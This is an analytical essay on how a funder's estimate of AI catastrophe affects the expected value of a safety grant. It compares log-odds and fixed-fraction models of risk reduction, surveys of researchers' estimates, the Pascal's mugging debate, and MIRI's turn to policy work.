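# Why very high estimates of AI catastrophe can lower the expected value of funding safety work

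## What the value of a safety grant depends on

AI safety work is research, policy work and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Foundations and private donors fund part of it through grants. A funder who wants to do the most good with a limited budget can compare grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Most of the attention in this area goes to the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People in the field call this catastrophe estimate P(doom).

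A funder who believes AI catastrophe is 99% likely may have good reason to value a $1 million safety grant less than a funder who puts the chance at 20%, even though the danger is about five times as great at 99%. Breaking the grant's value into its parts shows why.

### The basic equation

Let s be the survival probability, which is one minus the catastrophe estimate. Let V be the value of what survival preserves: the difference in value between a future in which humanity avoids the catastrophe and a future in which it does not. If the catastrophe counts as zero, the future has an expected value of sV before anyone makes the grant. Now suppose the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by a small amount Δ, its marginal reduction. The expected value becomes (s + Δ)V, and the grant is worth the difference:

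(s + Δ)V − sV = ΔV

The s cancels. A funder should then make the grant if ΔV is greater than W, the good that the same money would do in its best other use. (Δ is a net figure. If the project might also cause a catastrophe, that chance comes off it.)

Suppose that a $1 million grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If a health charity would save 200 lives with the same money, the safety grant saves more as long as Δ, the reduction in probability, is greater than one in 40 million. This calculation doesn't require knowing whether the probability of catastrophe is 20% or 99%.

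So the catastrophe estimate can matter only by changing Δ, V or W. It limits Δ in one trivial way, since no grant can remove more risk than exists. To that extent, a greater danger can make a grant more valuable. But a grant that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million is far below this limit whether the estimate is 20% or 99%. The limit would matter only if the estimate were below one in a million.

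### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Δ is hard to estimate directly, so many funders in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, break the value of extra money into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the approach around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In his version, the units cancel when the factors are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

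The table applies his definitions to the $1 million grant. It assumes that the field already has $200 million, so the grant adds 0.5%, and that each 1% of extra money solves 0.001% of the problem.

| Factor | Definition | Catastrophe at 20% | Catastrophe at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Lives saved in expectation per 1% of the problem solved | 16 million | 79.2 million |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved per 1% more money | 0.001 | 0.001 |
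| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in money from the grant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | Lives saved in expectation by the grant | 8,000 | 39,600 |

With tractability set at 0.001 in both columns, the grant is worth almost five times as much at 99% as at 20%. The difference comes from scale, because solving all of a 99% problem saves more people than solving all of a 20% problem. But the definitions don't require tractability to be the same at both estimates. If tractability at 99% is less than about a fifth of what it is at 20%, the grant is worth more at 20%.

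Two of the method's known weaknesses matter here. Separating tractability from neglectedness makes sense when returns diminish so that each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a counterexample, a pile of rubbish in a backyard. Each load costs about the same to haul away however much money has already been spent on the job, so knowing how neglected it is doesn't help a donor. For such cases, Kwa suggests directly estimating what share of the problem each dollar solves.

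The other weakness is more serious for anyone with a very high catastrophe estimate. *ITN 201*, a guide to pitfalls in importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) calculations, warns that a problem can be vast and neglected even though only a small part of it can be worked on today. One repair is to count only that part when estimating the problem's scale. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and thinks that 95 of those percentage points are beyond anyone's reach, would then count only 4 points. That is a smaller problem than the 20 points counted by someone who puts the chance at 20% and thinks all of it is open to influence.

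### Absolute, relative and log-odds reductions

Whether tractability stays the same depends on how one expects safety work to affect risk, and people commonly state a reduction in risk in three ways. For example, a large programme, much bigger than any single grant, might lower the risk from 20% to 18%.

The programme reduces the risk by 2 percentage points in absolute terms, or by a tenth in relative terms. Its effect can also be measured in log-odds. The odds of survival are s/(1 − s), so the programme raises them from 0.80/0.20 = 4 to 0.82/0.18 ≈ 4.56, multiplying them by about 1.14. Multiplying the odds by 1.14 adds about 0.13 to their natural logarithm, whatever the starting odds.

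At 20% risk, these three descriptions refer to the same event, so a funder can use any of them. The choice matters a great deal when the funder applies the result to a world where the risk is 99%.

| What stays the same at 99% | New risk | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| The absolute reduction (2 points) | 97% | 2 |
| The relative reduction (a tenth) | 89.1% | 9.9 |
| The log-odds step (odds × 1.14) | 98.86% | 0.14 |

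The basic equation uses only the percentage-point reduction in risk. With V held fixed, the same programme is therefore worth as much at 99% risk as at 20% (top row), five times as much (middle row), or about a fifteenth as much (bottom row). The earlier calculation held tractability constant, so it implicitly used the middle row. In the bottom row, the relative reduction in risk drops from a tenth to about 0.14%. This 72-fold fall in tractability far outweighs the fivefold gain in scale.

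None of this shows which row is right. Using a constant log-odds step means assuming that survival follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as effort grows, and that assumption needs to be justified. A constant relative reduction also needs to be justified, though people adopt it so readily that they may not notice it is an assumption.

### The charge of chasing tiny probabilities

People also confuse the size of a risk with the size of a reduction when they argue about whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment of that name, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward, so that even a minute chance that he is honest appears to justify paying. Critics sometimes say AI safety work is a case of this, and defenders often answer that the charge must fail because P(doom) is high.

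In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a wallet. The chance that he can do so is one in a "bajillion", though ten bajillion people stand to gain. The offer is a mugging because handing over the wallet has only a minute chance of changing anything. Pointing out that hell has a probability of 50% wouldn't help the stranger's case, since that minute chance would be the same even if the coin were weighted 99% towards hell.

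In the terms used above, Thornley argues that a high catastrophe estimate gives no information about Δ without a premise connecting them. In the replies to *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, one reader objects that people usually take the premise for granted because they are discussing what a government or society should do, and a whole society plausibly could cut the risk a great deal. Thornley accepts this for governments, but he finds the premise far too doubtful to leave unstated when a person is deciding how to spend a career. A funder has more leverage than an individual but much less than a state.

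Thornley himself does not think that safety work is a mugging, because the outcome is still far from settled and almost anyone is within about four degrees of separation of the presidents and company heads whose decisions will matter. A person can influence those leaders through a chain of other people.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because it shows that a chain of acquaintance exists but gives little evidence of how much influence passes along it. If each of four links has a 10% chance of carrying the message, and the person at the end really can avert the catastrophe, the chance of success is one in 10,000. If each link has a 1% chance, it is one in 100 million, and the grant would have a lower expected value than the health charity in the example above. Gregory Lewis points out in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that people routinely insure and protect themselves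 against one-in-a-million risks, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. He is referring to the probability of the risk. If his threshold is applied instead to the probability of making a difference, it falls between the two chains' chances of success, so the conclusion depends heavily on a guess about how persuadable the people in between are.

Another reply to Thornley's post, more helpful to funders, is that if many small actions together change the risk a lot, it would be foolish to refuse every one of them because each contributes little. Ten thousand people who can jointly lower the probability of catastrophe by several percentage points have no reason to see their situation as a Pascal's mugging. This seems to answer the worry about tiny probabilities as such, but it doesn't give the value of the next grant. Dividing the total effect by the number of grants gives an average,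 and the next grant may do much less than that.

### How far estimates differ

Some AI researchers hold views like those of the two applicants. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers' median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median in 2023 was 5%. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled.

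Estimates depend a good deal on who answers, and also on the exact event in question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience beforehand, but that audience had chosen to come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concerns a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, a lower bar than extinction. Its median expert put the probability at 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

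Some individuals give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of extinction risk from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is close to a default risk, meaning the risk if nobody makes any further safety effort. Someone could accept that figure and still expect the actual risk to be lower because they expect further safety effort.

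The best-known view that AI catastrophe is nearly certain comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage, but he and Soares claim that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person could accept that claim and still think there is a fair chance that nobody will build it. For that person, a grant that makes building it less likely is very valuable. If building it brings a 99% risk and not building it brings none, each percentage point cut from the chance of building it lowers the risk by 0.99 percentage points. A funder who hears "99%" should therefore ask what the figure is conditional on before drawing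 any conclusion about the grant.

### How a high estimate could lower a grant's value

In the basic equation, a high estimate of catastrophe could weaken the case for a grant in three ways. It could lower Δ, if near-certainty of catastrophe is a sign that a grant can do little to change the outcome. It could lower V, because part of the total may be background risk that the grant doesn't reduce, and saving people from one disaster is worth less if another is likely to strike them soon afterwards, in this century or a later one. It could also raise W relative to ΔV, because the prospect of catastrophe changes which other uses of the money do the most good.

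In all of these cases, the funder's estimate is the one that matters. The applicant's estimate does not itself change the risk, and a funder who disagrees with it can use a different number. But the applicant's estimate may still affect Δ by influencing what work they choose to do. Someone convinced that every ordinary plan will fail will think they have less to lose from a project with a small chance of averting catastrophe and some chance of causing one.

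## Whether near-certain catastrophe means that little can be done

A high estimate of the probability of catastrophe lowers Δ, the marginal reduction in risk from a grant, only if whatever makes catastrophe likely also makes it hard to prevent.

1. A given amount of safety effort multiplies the odds of survival by roughly the same factor, whatever those odds were to begin with.
2. When survival is very unlikely, multiplying its odds by even a large factor adds almost nothing to its probability.
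3. Therefore, if catastrophe is nearly certain, a given amount of effort adds almost nothing to the probability of survival.

If catastrophe is nearly certain, survival is unlikely by simple arithmetic. But the argument depends on the assumption that effort multiplies the odds of survival, which is a claim about how the world works.

### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An investor called Amber asks a security expert called Coral to help a start-up that has raised $100 million and wants to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its staff plan to start thinking about security once they have a working prototype, and its head, Mr. Topaz, doesn't seem worried that anyone might trick the drones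 into giving money away. Amber pleads that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would do a great deal of good.

Coral answers that hard work can't simply add ten percentage points to the chance of success of a project like this one. She puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1. If she passes on a few tips without offending Mr. Topaz, she might multiply his chance of success by five, which would bring the odds against him down to 200,000 to 1. To the nearest tenth of a percent, his chance would still be 0.0%. If the project had a 15% chance, Coral says, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

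The gains in her two cases differ by a factor of about 80,000. The fivefold improvement adds four in a million to Mr. Topaz's chance of success. For a project with a 15% chance, multiplying the odds by five would raise the chance to about 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points.

Yudkowsky later applied this reasoning to AI, and in 2022 he proposed scoring safety work by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. But a gain that rounds to zero for a drone company may not be negligible when everyone's life is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, an extra four-in-a-million chance of survival would save 32,000 lives in expectation. The health charity from the earlier example would need $160 million to save that many. A funder choosing between the two should therefore buy the fivefold improvement if it costs less than $160 million, even though humanity's chances would still round to 0.0%.

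### How much a given push adds

The S-shaped curve gives an exact answer to the question of how much is lost at the extremes. Write x for the log-odds of survival:

x = ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln s − ln(1 − s)

Differentiating with respect to s gives

dx/ds = 1/s + 1/(1 − s) = 1/(s(1 − s))

and turning this upside down gives the slope of the curve:

ds/dx = s(1 − s)

So if a grant adds a small amount k to the log-odds of survival, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about k × s(1 − s). The slope, s(1 − s), is 0.25 when survival and catastrophe are equally likely, and it falls towards zero as either becomes certain. The table shows the slope and the effect of a much larger change, doubling the odds of survival.

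| Catastrophe estimate | Survival probability | Slope, s(1 − s) | Survival after the odds double | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0099 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 97.4% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0099 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

For a small push, the curve is symmetric. A funder who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 90% should value the same small grant equally, since the slope is 0.09 for both. Anyone who uses the curve to argue that a 99% estimate makes safety grants a poor buy has to say the same about a 1% estimate. On this curve, a small grant is worth most when the estimate is near 50%.

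Large improvements in the odds of survival have less symmetric effects than small ones, and they add more to the probability of survival when it is low. Doubling the odds adds 4.5 percentage points when survival has a 5% chance, but only 2.4 when it has a 95% chance, because the change moves a low probability towards the steep part of the curve and a high one away from it. Multiplying the odds by m adds the most when the survival probability, s, equals 1/(1 + √m). This is 41% for a doubling and about 9% for a programme that multiplies the odds by 100, which would raise the probability to about 91%. So on this model, a vast programme of that kind should be most valuable to a government when the risk of catastrophe is around 91%, while a small grant should be most valuable to a foundation when the risk is around 50%.

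At 20% risk, the $1 million grant from the earlier example lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a million and saved 8,000 lives. At 99% risk, the same step in log-odds lowers the probability by about one in 16 million and saves about 500 lives. That is still more than the 200 lives that the health charity would save. The charity would save more only if the funder's estimate were above about 99.6%.

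This threshold depends heavily on how much the grant lowers the risk at a 20% estimate. If that reduction were only one in 10 million, the charity would have the higher expected value at any estimate above about 96%.

### When effort removes a fixed share of the risk

Now suppose that effort removes a fixed fraction f of whatever risk exists. If the risk is r, the gain is

Δ = f × r

and it keeps rising all the way to certain catastrophe.

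The log-odds model is the special case in which f is proportional to the chance of survival, s. Since r = 1 − s, the gain k × s(1 − s) equals (k × s) × r, so f = k × s. Raising the risk from 20% to 99% cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 1%, so f also falls 80-fold.

The argument also works if f falls less steeply, since any fall of more than about fivefold outweighs the increase in the risk. If f shrinks with the square root of the survival probability, for example, it falls about ninefold, and the grant is worth a little over half as much at 99% as at 20%. A funder can therefore doubt the logistic curve and still accept the conclusion, as long as they think the risk is somewhat harder to reduce when catastrophe is nearly certain.

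Near-certain catastrophe doesn't always mean that little can be done. If astronomers are 99% sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and a mission to deflect it has a one in ten chance of working, the mission lowers the risk by 9.9 percentage points. If they had put the chance of impact at 20%, the same mission would lower it by only 2 points. How sure they are of the asteroid's path has no bearing on whether the mission would work. Mr. Topaz's company is different, because the attitude that makes failure so likely also stops Coral's advice from doing any good.

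The two cases differ in whether one success is enough. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described several "saving throws", or ways humanity might avoid disaster even if part of the case for AI risk is right. In Rohin Shah's summary of the interview, there may turn out to be no problem, a little effort may be enough to cope with it, or people may agree not to build the AI systems that would destroy value. Any one of these would be enough to avoid disaster.

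If the saving throws are independent, the risk is the product of their chances of failing. Suppose there are three, with failure probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%. The risk is then 12%. Work that lowers the 60% to 54% reduces the risk to 10.8%, a cut of one tenth, and the cut would be one tenth whatever the other two probabilities were. If the other two saving throws were certain to fail, the same work would reduce the risk from 60% to 54%, which is 6 percentage points instead of 1.2. In this fixed-fraction model, the work is more valuable when the other saving throws are more likely to fail.

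The structure can also be reversed, so that humanity survives only if three separate things all go right. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8%. Work that raises one of them from 20% to 22% raises the chance of survival to 0.88%, a gain of 0.08 points. If the other two had an 80% chance each, the same work would add 1.28 points, 16 times as much. Effort here multiplies the probability of survival by a fixed factor. When that probability is small, this is almost the same as multiplying the odds, so the log-odds premise holds at the low probabilities on which the argument depends.

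Coral thinks about security in the second way. She wants a team building a secure operating system to have experienced security professionals with real authority, at least one of them a cofounder, as well as extra development time and much narrower ambitions. A team that meets only one of these demands gains very little.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI safety is like this. Shah thinks the main disagreement between MIRI and machine learning researchers is probably about trial and error. The researchers expect to try many things until something works, whereas MIRI expects the problem to be so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work. If MIRI is right, more effort of the ordinary kind will mostly produce more false solutions. The difficulty of the problem would then explain both the very high estimate and the low tractability, and the argument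 would hold for grants that pay for that kind of work.

### How far away success is

A simple model, which came out of the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal, shows how a constant step in log-odds could arise. Suppose that humanity survives only if the quality of its safety research reaches some threshold T in time. Nobody can predict exactly how good the research will be, so treat its quality as a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution) with mean μ and spread b. The chance that it passes the threshold is

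s = 1/(1 + e^((T − μ)/b))

and so the log-odds of survival are

ln(s/(1 − s)) = (μ − T)/b

Raising the expected quality of the research by one unit adds 1/b to the log-odds, wherever the threshold lies. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree about how much progress a piece of research makes but disagree about whether it will save anyone. Similarly, two people trying to open a combination lock can agree that finding one digit makes a correct guess ten times as likely, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

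The result depends on the shape of the distribution, and there is no strong reason to prefer the logistic one. With a normal distribution, a small improvement in research is worth about a tenth as much at 99% risk as at 20%, compared with about a sixteenth for the logistic. Both shapes support the argument. The argument fails, however, if each new unit of work has the same chance of solving the problem no matter how many units have failed before. Each unit then removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, as in the fixed-fraction model. Under this assumption, catastrophe is nearly certain only while people have done very little work, which is when the next unit lowers the risk the most.

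Some people in effective altruism prefer a rule of thumb that makes no claim about thresholds. They assume that each doubling of the total effort so far cuts the risk by a set percentage, perhaps 5% or 10%. At 10% per doubling, adding $1 million to a field that has already had $200 million removes about 0.08% of the risk. Adding it to a field that has had $2 billion removes about a tenth as much. Returns diminish under this rule, so a field's first 500 researchers achieve more than its next 500. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is nearly certain without any effort should also expect the same effort to achieve more, since the percentage cut applies to a larger risk.

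The rule is only as accurate as its percentage cut per doubling, which people mostly guess. In the running example, the grant lowered a 20% risk by one in a million, which amounts to a cut of about 0.07% per doubling. At 10% per doubling, the same grant would do about 150 times as much good. That difference is far larger than the 16-fold difference between catastrophe estimates of 20% and 99% in the log-odds model. A funder might therefore learn more from studying what past spending has achieved than from settling their catastrophe estimate.

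Diminishing returns also bring out an ambiguity in the word "doomed". Someone may think catastrophe is nearly certain because the problem is extremely hard, or because hardly anyone has worked on it. Suppose that the odds of survival are proportional to the total spent, so that

s/(1 − s) = E/H

where E is the spending so far and H is the amount that would give an even chance of survival. Each doubling of the spending then doubles the odds, which is a log-odds model through and through. The amounts in the table are invented and very optimistic, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

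| State of the field | Spent so far (E) | Needed for an even chance (H) | Catastrophe estimate | Points removed by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded, moderate problem | $200 million | $50 million | 20% | 0.08 |
| Well funded, very hard problem | $200 million | $19.8 billion | 99% | 0.005 |
| Almost unfunded, moderate problem | $0.5 million | $50 million | 99% | 1.9 |

Two of these fields face a 99% risk, but the next $1 million does nearly 400 times as much in the one where work has hardly begun. It also does about 24 times as much there as in the well-funded field where the risk is only 20%. So even a funder who accepts that effort multiplies the odds can't infer low tractability from a 99% estimate without also knowing how much effort has already gone into the field.

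### Default risk and the effort that others will make

The value of a grant depends on the risk that will remain after other people's efforts. The almost unfunded field is therefore a good buy only if it would otherwise stay almost unfunded. If other donors are about to put $200 million into it anyway, the 20% row applies, and the $1 million is worth 0.08 points. The 99% is only the default risk, which doesn't account for the other donors' money.

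The default risk and the overall risk can differ widely. Suppose the risk is 90% by default, an all-out international programme would lower it to 30%, and the programme has an even chance of happening. The overall risk is then 60%. Someone with these views might say "90%" in one conversation and "60%" in another, and a funder who hears only one of the numbers could misjudge a grant badly.

A research grant might add a small step to the log-odds of survival whether or not the programme happens. The slope of the curve is 0.09 if the programme doesn't happen and 0.21 if it does, so the grant's expected effect is proportional to the average, 0.15. Calculating the slope from the default risk of 90% gives 0.09, which is too low, while the overall risk of 60% gives 0.24, which is too high because the actual risk will be either 90% or 30%.

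By contrast, an advocacy grant that makes the programme one percentage point more likely lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points, because the programme would lower the risk by 60 points. If the default risk were higher and the programme could still bring it down to 30%, that reduction would be larger and the advocacy more valuable.

Other people's efforts matter even more when success needs several contributions. If a combination lock has three dials and allows only one attempt, finding one digit raises the chance of opening it from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. But if two other people are sure to find the other two digits, finding the last one raises the chance from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90 points, so the same work is worth 100 times as much.

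Coral's numbers show the same pattern. Nine successive fivefold improvements would turn odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against success into odds of almost 2 to 1 in favour. The first adds four in a million to the chance of success, and the ninth adds 38 percentage points. If each of nine funders looks only at the current odds, all of them may decline, although together they could have made success more likely than failure. A funder who thinks success is very unlikely should therefore find out what the others plan to do before concluding that a grant is pointless.

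This reply has less force against someone who says "99%" after taking all of those plans into account. They have already considered the other eight improvements and believe that most won't come or won't work. Their estimate is evidence that a small addition to the existing plans will achieve little, but it is weaker evidence about a grant that would change those plans.

### Optimists who disagree about tractability

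A low estimate doesn't guarantee that effort will be worthwhile, either. AI Impacts interviewed several researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI, and they disagreed about whether more safety work was worth doing.

Christiano was strongly in favour of work on AI safety. In an interview on 13 August 2019, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that AI poses a large risk and that safety work is both neglected and tractable. According to Shah, he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and thought that a concerted effort by longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-run future) could bring this down to 5% because so few people were working on the problem.

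These figures differ slightly from estimates of catastrophe because they also count outcomes well short of extinction. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. By then he guessed that failure to align AI, meaning to make it try to do what people want, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Still, Christiano's 2019 figures show how much depends on the premise about odds. If they are treated as probabilities, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% raises the odds of survival from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. If a similar effort multiplied the odds by 2.1 for someone who starts at a 99% risk, it would lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 5 for Christiano. If it halved the risk instead, the reduction would be 49.5 points. Christiano's claim that effort could halve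 the risk doesn't support either assumption over the other, because he was describing a world in which the risk was already low.

The economist Robin Hanson was also relatively optimistic, but he thought that most safety work at the time would be wasted. Shah reports that Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor the problem. Hanson thought that effort would become much more effective once the problem was clear or people had a concrete design to work with, and he saw neither yet. His reason for waiting is weaker now that researchers can study capable AI systems directly. But his position shows that someone can give a low estimate of catastrophe and still consider the problem hard to make progress on, as the symmetric curve would suggest, although his reasoning was about timing.

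### Giving up on one approach

MIRI has kept working despite a very high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. After years of technical research into alignment, it now prioritizes policy, communications and research on technical governance. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It believes that nothing less will prevent the destruction of humanity and that this path, though difficult, is the most viable. A member of MIRI's communications team says that some alignment research continues, "though much less than before".

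MIRI turned to policy work because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers responded to warnings about extinction in 2023 better than it had expected. It still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that everything else was even less likely to.

The log-odds argument recommends this when applied to one approach at a time. Suppose that catastrophe is certain unless either technical research succeeds, which has a 0.1% chance, or governments agree to a shutdown, which has a 2% chance. The overall risk is about 98%. Doubling the odds of technical success lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points, while doubling the odds of a shutdown lowers it by about 1.9, almost 20 times as much. Someone who knows only the overall risk cannot tell which improvement would help more.

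Coral reasons similarly about the drones. She despairs only of Mr. Topaz's project, which she won't try to rescue. She would still like to see secure drones, and suggests that Amber could try to start another project under somebody who is good at thinking about security. She warns that a careful competitor would need far more resources than Mr. Topaz has, or some other major advantage.

A similar curve applies to a change of approach, however. If a worldwide shutdown has a 2% chance, it is also near the bottom of its curve, and a campaign that doubles the chance adds only about 2 percentage points. If the chance is one in a million, campaigning for a shutdown is as unpromising as advising Mr. Topaz. MIRI's turn to policy makes sense only if the odds of success there are better, or easier to multiply. MIRI believes they are, largely because of how people reacted to its warnings.

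Shah reports Christiano's view that even a discovery that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and people would then find it easier to agree not to. If Christiano is right, alignment research that fails could still make a campaign for a shutdown more tractable. A funder who doubts that research will produce a solution therefore has a reason to support it if it might produce convincing evidence of danger.

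Christiano and MIRI disagreed about how far evidence of this kind would move people. In 2019 Christiano didn't find the existing case for AI risk very compelling, so he wasn't surprised that few people cared about it, and he expected them to take better arguments more seriously. MIRI thought the case was already compelling. Shah points out that someone who thinks so should be more pessimistic about coordination, because on that view people have heard a good argument and failed to act on it. The friendlier response in 2023 is direct evidence on this disagreement, and it was reasonable for MIRI to become more hopeful about policy because of it. But concern among the public and officials is only an early step towards an agreement that binds the major powers.

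A funder can look for evidence on the technical side too. AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* reports that Christiano might change his mind based on whether future AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. Researchers can test both. A bad result would raise most people's catastrophe estimates, but it might also raise tractability, because researchers could study a real failure and test their remedies on it. In that case, a grant for safety research would become more valuable even as the outlook worsened.

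Using AI systems to do safety research might also greatly increase the amount of research that each dollar buys. In the model where the odds of survival are proportional to effort, a hundredfold increase raises the probability of survival from 1% to about 50%. But this model assumes that all research makes real progress. If MIRI is right that most attempts will only appear to work, a hundred times as many attempts will mainly produce more false solutions, and people's ability to tell them from real ones will limit progress. A grant to improve checking could then do more than one that pays for further attempts.

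When a company pauses training because of a safety problem, it shows that people inside the company can stop and are sometimes willing to. The shutdown MIRI seeks would require governments to stop every company at once, including those that would gain by continuing while a rival waits. A voluntary pause by one developer should therefore raise a funder's estimate of the chance of a shutdown only a little. A pause that competitors match should raise it more, and an agreement that governments can verify and enforce should raise it much more than either.

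## When one estimate covers hopeless, winnable and safe worlds

The models so far mostly treat a catastrophe estimate as a single point on a curve. But someone who says "90%" usually doesn't know how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. They may think the problem is probably impossible, but that humanity will solve it easily if it isn't. Or they may think the problem has a solution that humanity will probably miss. Both views can produce the same 90%, but a safety grant is much more likely to change the outcome if the problem is hard and solvable.

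A catastrophe estimate is an average over hopeless, winnable and safe worlds. A grant can't change the outcome in a hopeless world, where catastrophe happens regardless, or in a safe world, where humanity survives regardless. It can do good only in a winnable world, where the outcome is still open. The estimate doesn't show how likely the winnable worlds are.

### How spread reduces the value of a grant

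Let s now stand for the survival probability in a particular world, and let s̄ be its average over all the worlds a person considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Their catastrophe estimate is then 1 − s̄. Suppose that a small grant adds the same amount k to the log-odds of survival in every world. In each world it then adds about k × s(1 − s) to the probability of survival, as before, so its overall effect is k times the average slope of the curve:

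E[s(1 − s)] = s̄ − E[s²]

where E means the weighted average. The variance of s, which measures how much the worlds differ, is Var(s) = E[s²] − s̄². Substituting for E[s²] gives

E[s(1 − s)] = s̄(1 − s̄) − Var(s)

The first term on the right is the slope a funder would calculate from the headline estimate alone. The variance is subtracted from it, so the headline estimate sets an upper limit on the value of a small grant. Differences in risk between the worlds can reduce that value to as little as zero.

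The table applies this to the $1 million grant from the running example, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation when the risk is 20% in every world.

| What the person believes | Catastrophe estimate | Var(s) | Average slope | Lives saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival has a 10% chance in every world | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 4,500 |
| 80% of worlds are hopeless and 20% are evenly balanced | 90% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2,500 |
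| 90% of worlds are hopeless and 10% are safe | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival has a 50% chance in every world | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 12,500 |
| Half of worlds are hopeless and half are safe | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Three people who all put the chance of catastrophe at 90% should value the same grant at 4,500 lives, 2,500 lives and nothing. The person in the bottom row sounds moderate, but they think the outcome is already settled, although nobody knows which way. They should therefore value the grant at nothing, which is less than two of the three pessimists should.

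Still, if half of a moderate's worlds have a 10% chance of survival and the other half have a 90% chance, the average slope is 0.09, the same as for a pessimist who gives every world a 10% chance. The moderate's worlds must be split even more extremely than this before the pessimist's slope is higher. A funder who knows only the overall estimate should therefore still expect a small grant to improve the odds of survival more if the estimate of catastrophe is 50% than if it is 99%.

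The grant matches the health charity from the earlier example when the average slope is 0.004. An evenly balanced world has a slope of 0.25, so a 1.6% chance of being in one is enough to reach that average, even if every other world is hopeless. Someone with that view would put the risk of catastrophe at 99.2%.

For a large programme, the spread of survival chances across worlds matters more. A programme that multiplies the odds of survival by 100 adds about 82 percentage points if every world has a 10% chance of survival. If 80% of worlds are hopeless and the rest have a 50% chance, it adds only about 10, because effort can't help in the hopeless worlds. The gain differs between the two cases by a factor of less than two for a small grant and more than eight for the programme.

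### When effort works better in some worlds

The identity depends on effort adding the same amount to the log-odds in every world, and there is no strong reason to expect that. Research probably makes more progress where the problem is easier. If it works twice as well in the evenly balanced worlds as the table assumes, the pessimist who thinks 80% of worlds are hopeless should value the grant at 5,000 lives, compared with 4,500 for the pessimist who thinks all worlds are alike.

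The average gain also doesn't depend on the variance if effort removes a fixed fraction f of the risk in every world. The gain is then f(1 − s̄). But a world where effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk isn't hopeless, so someone who believes some worlds are hopeless can't apply this model to every world. In every case, the grant's overall effect is the sum of its effects in each world, weighted by their probabilities, so a funder who can estimate those effects directly doesn't need the identity.

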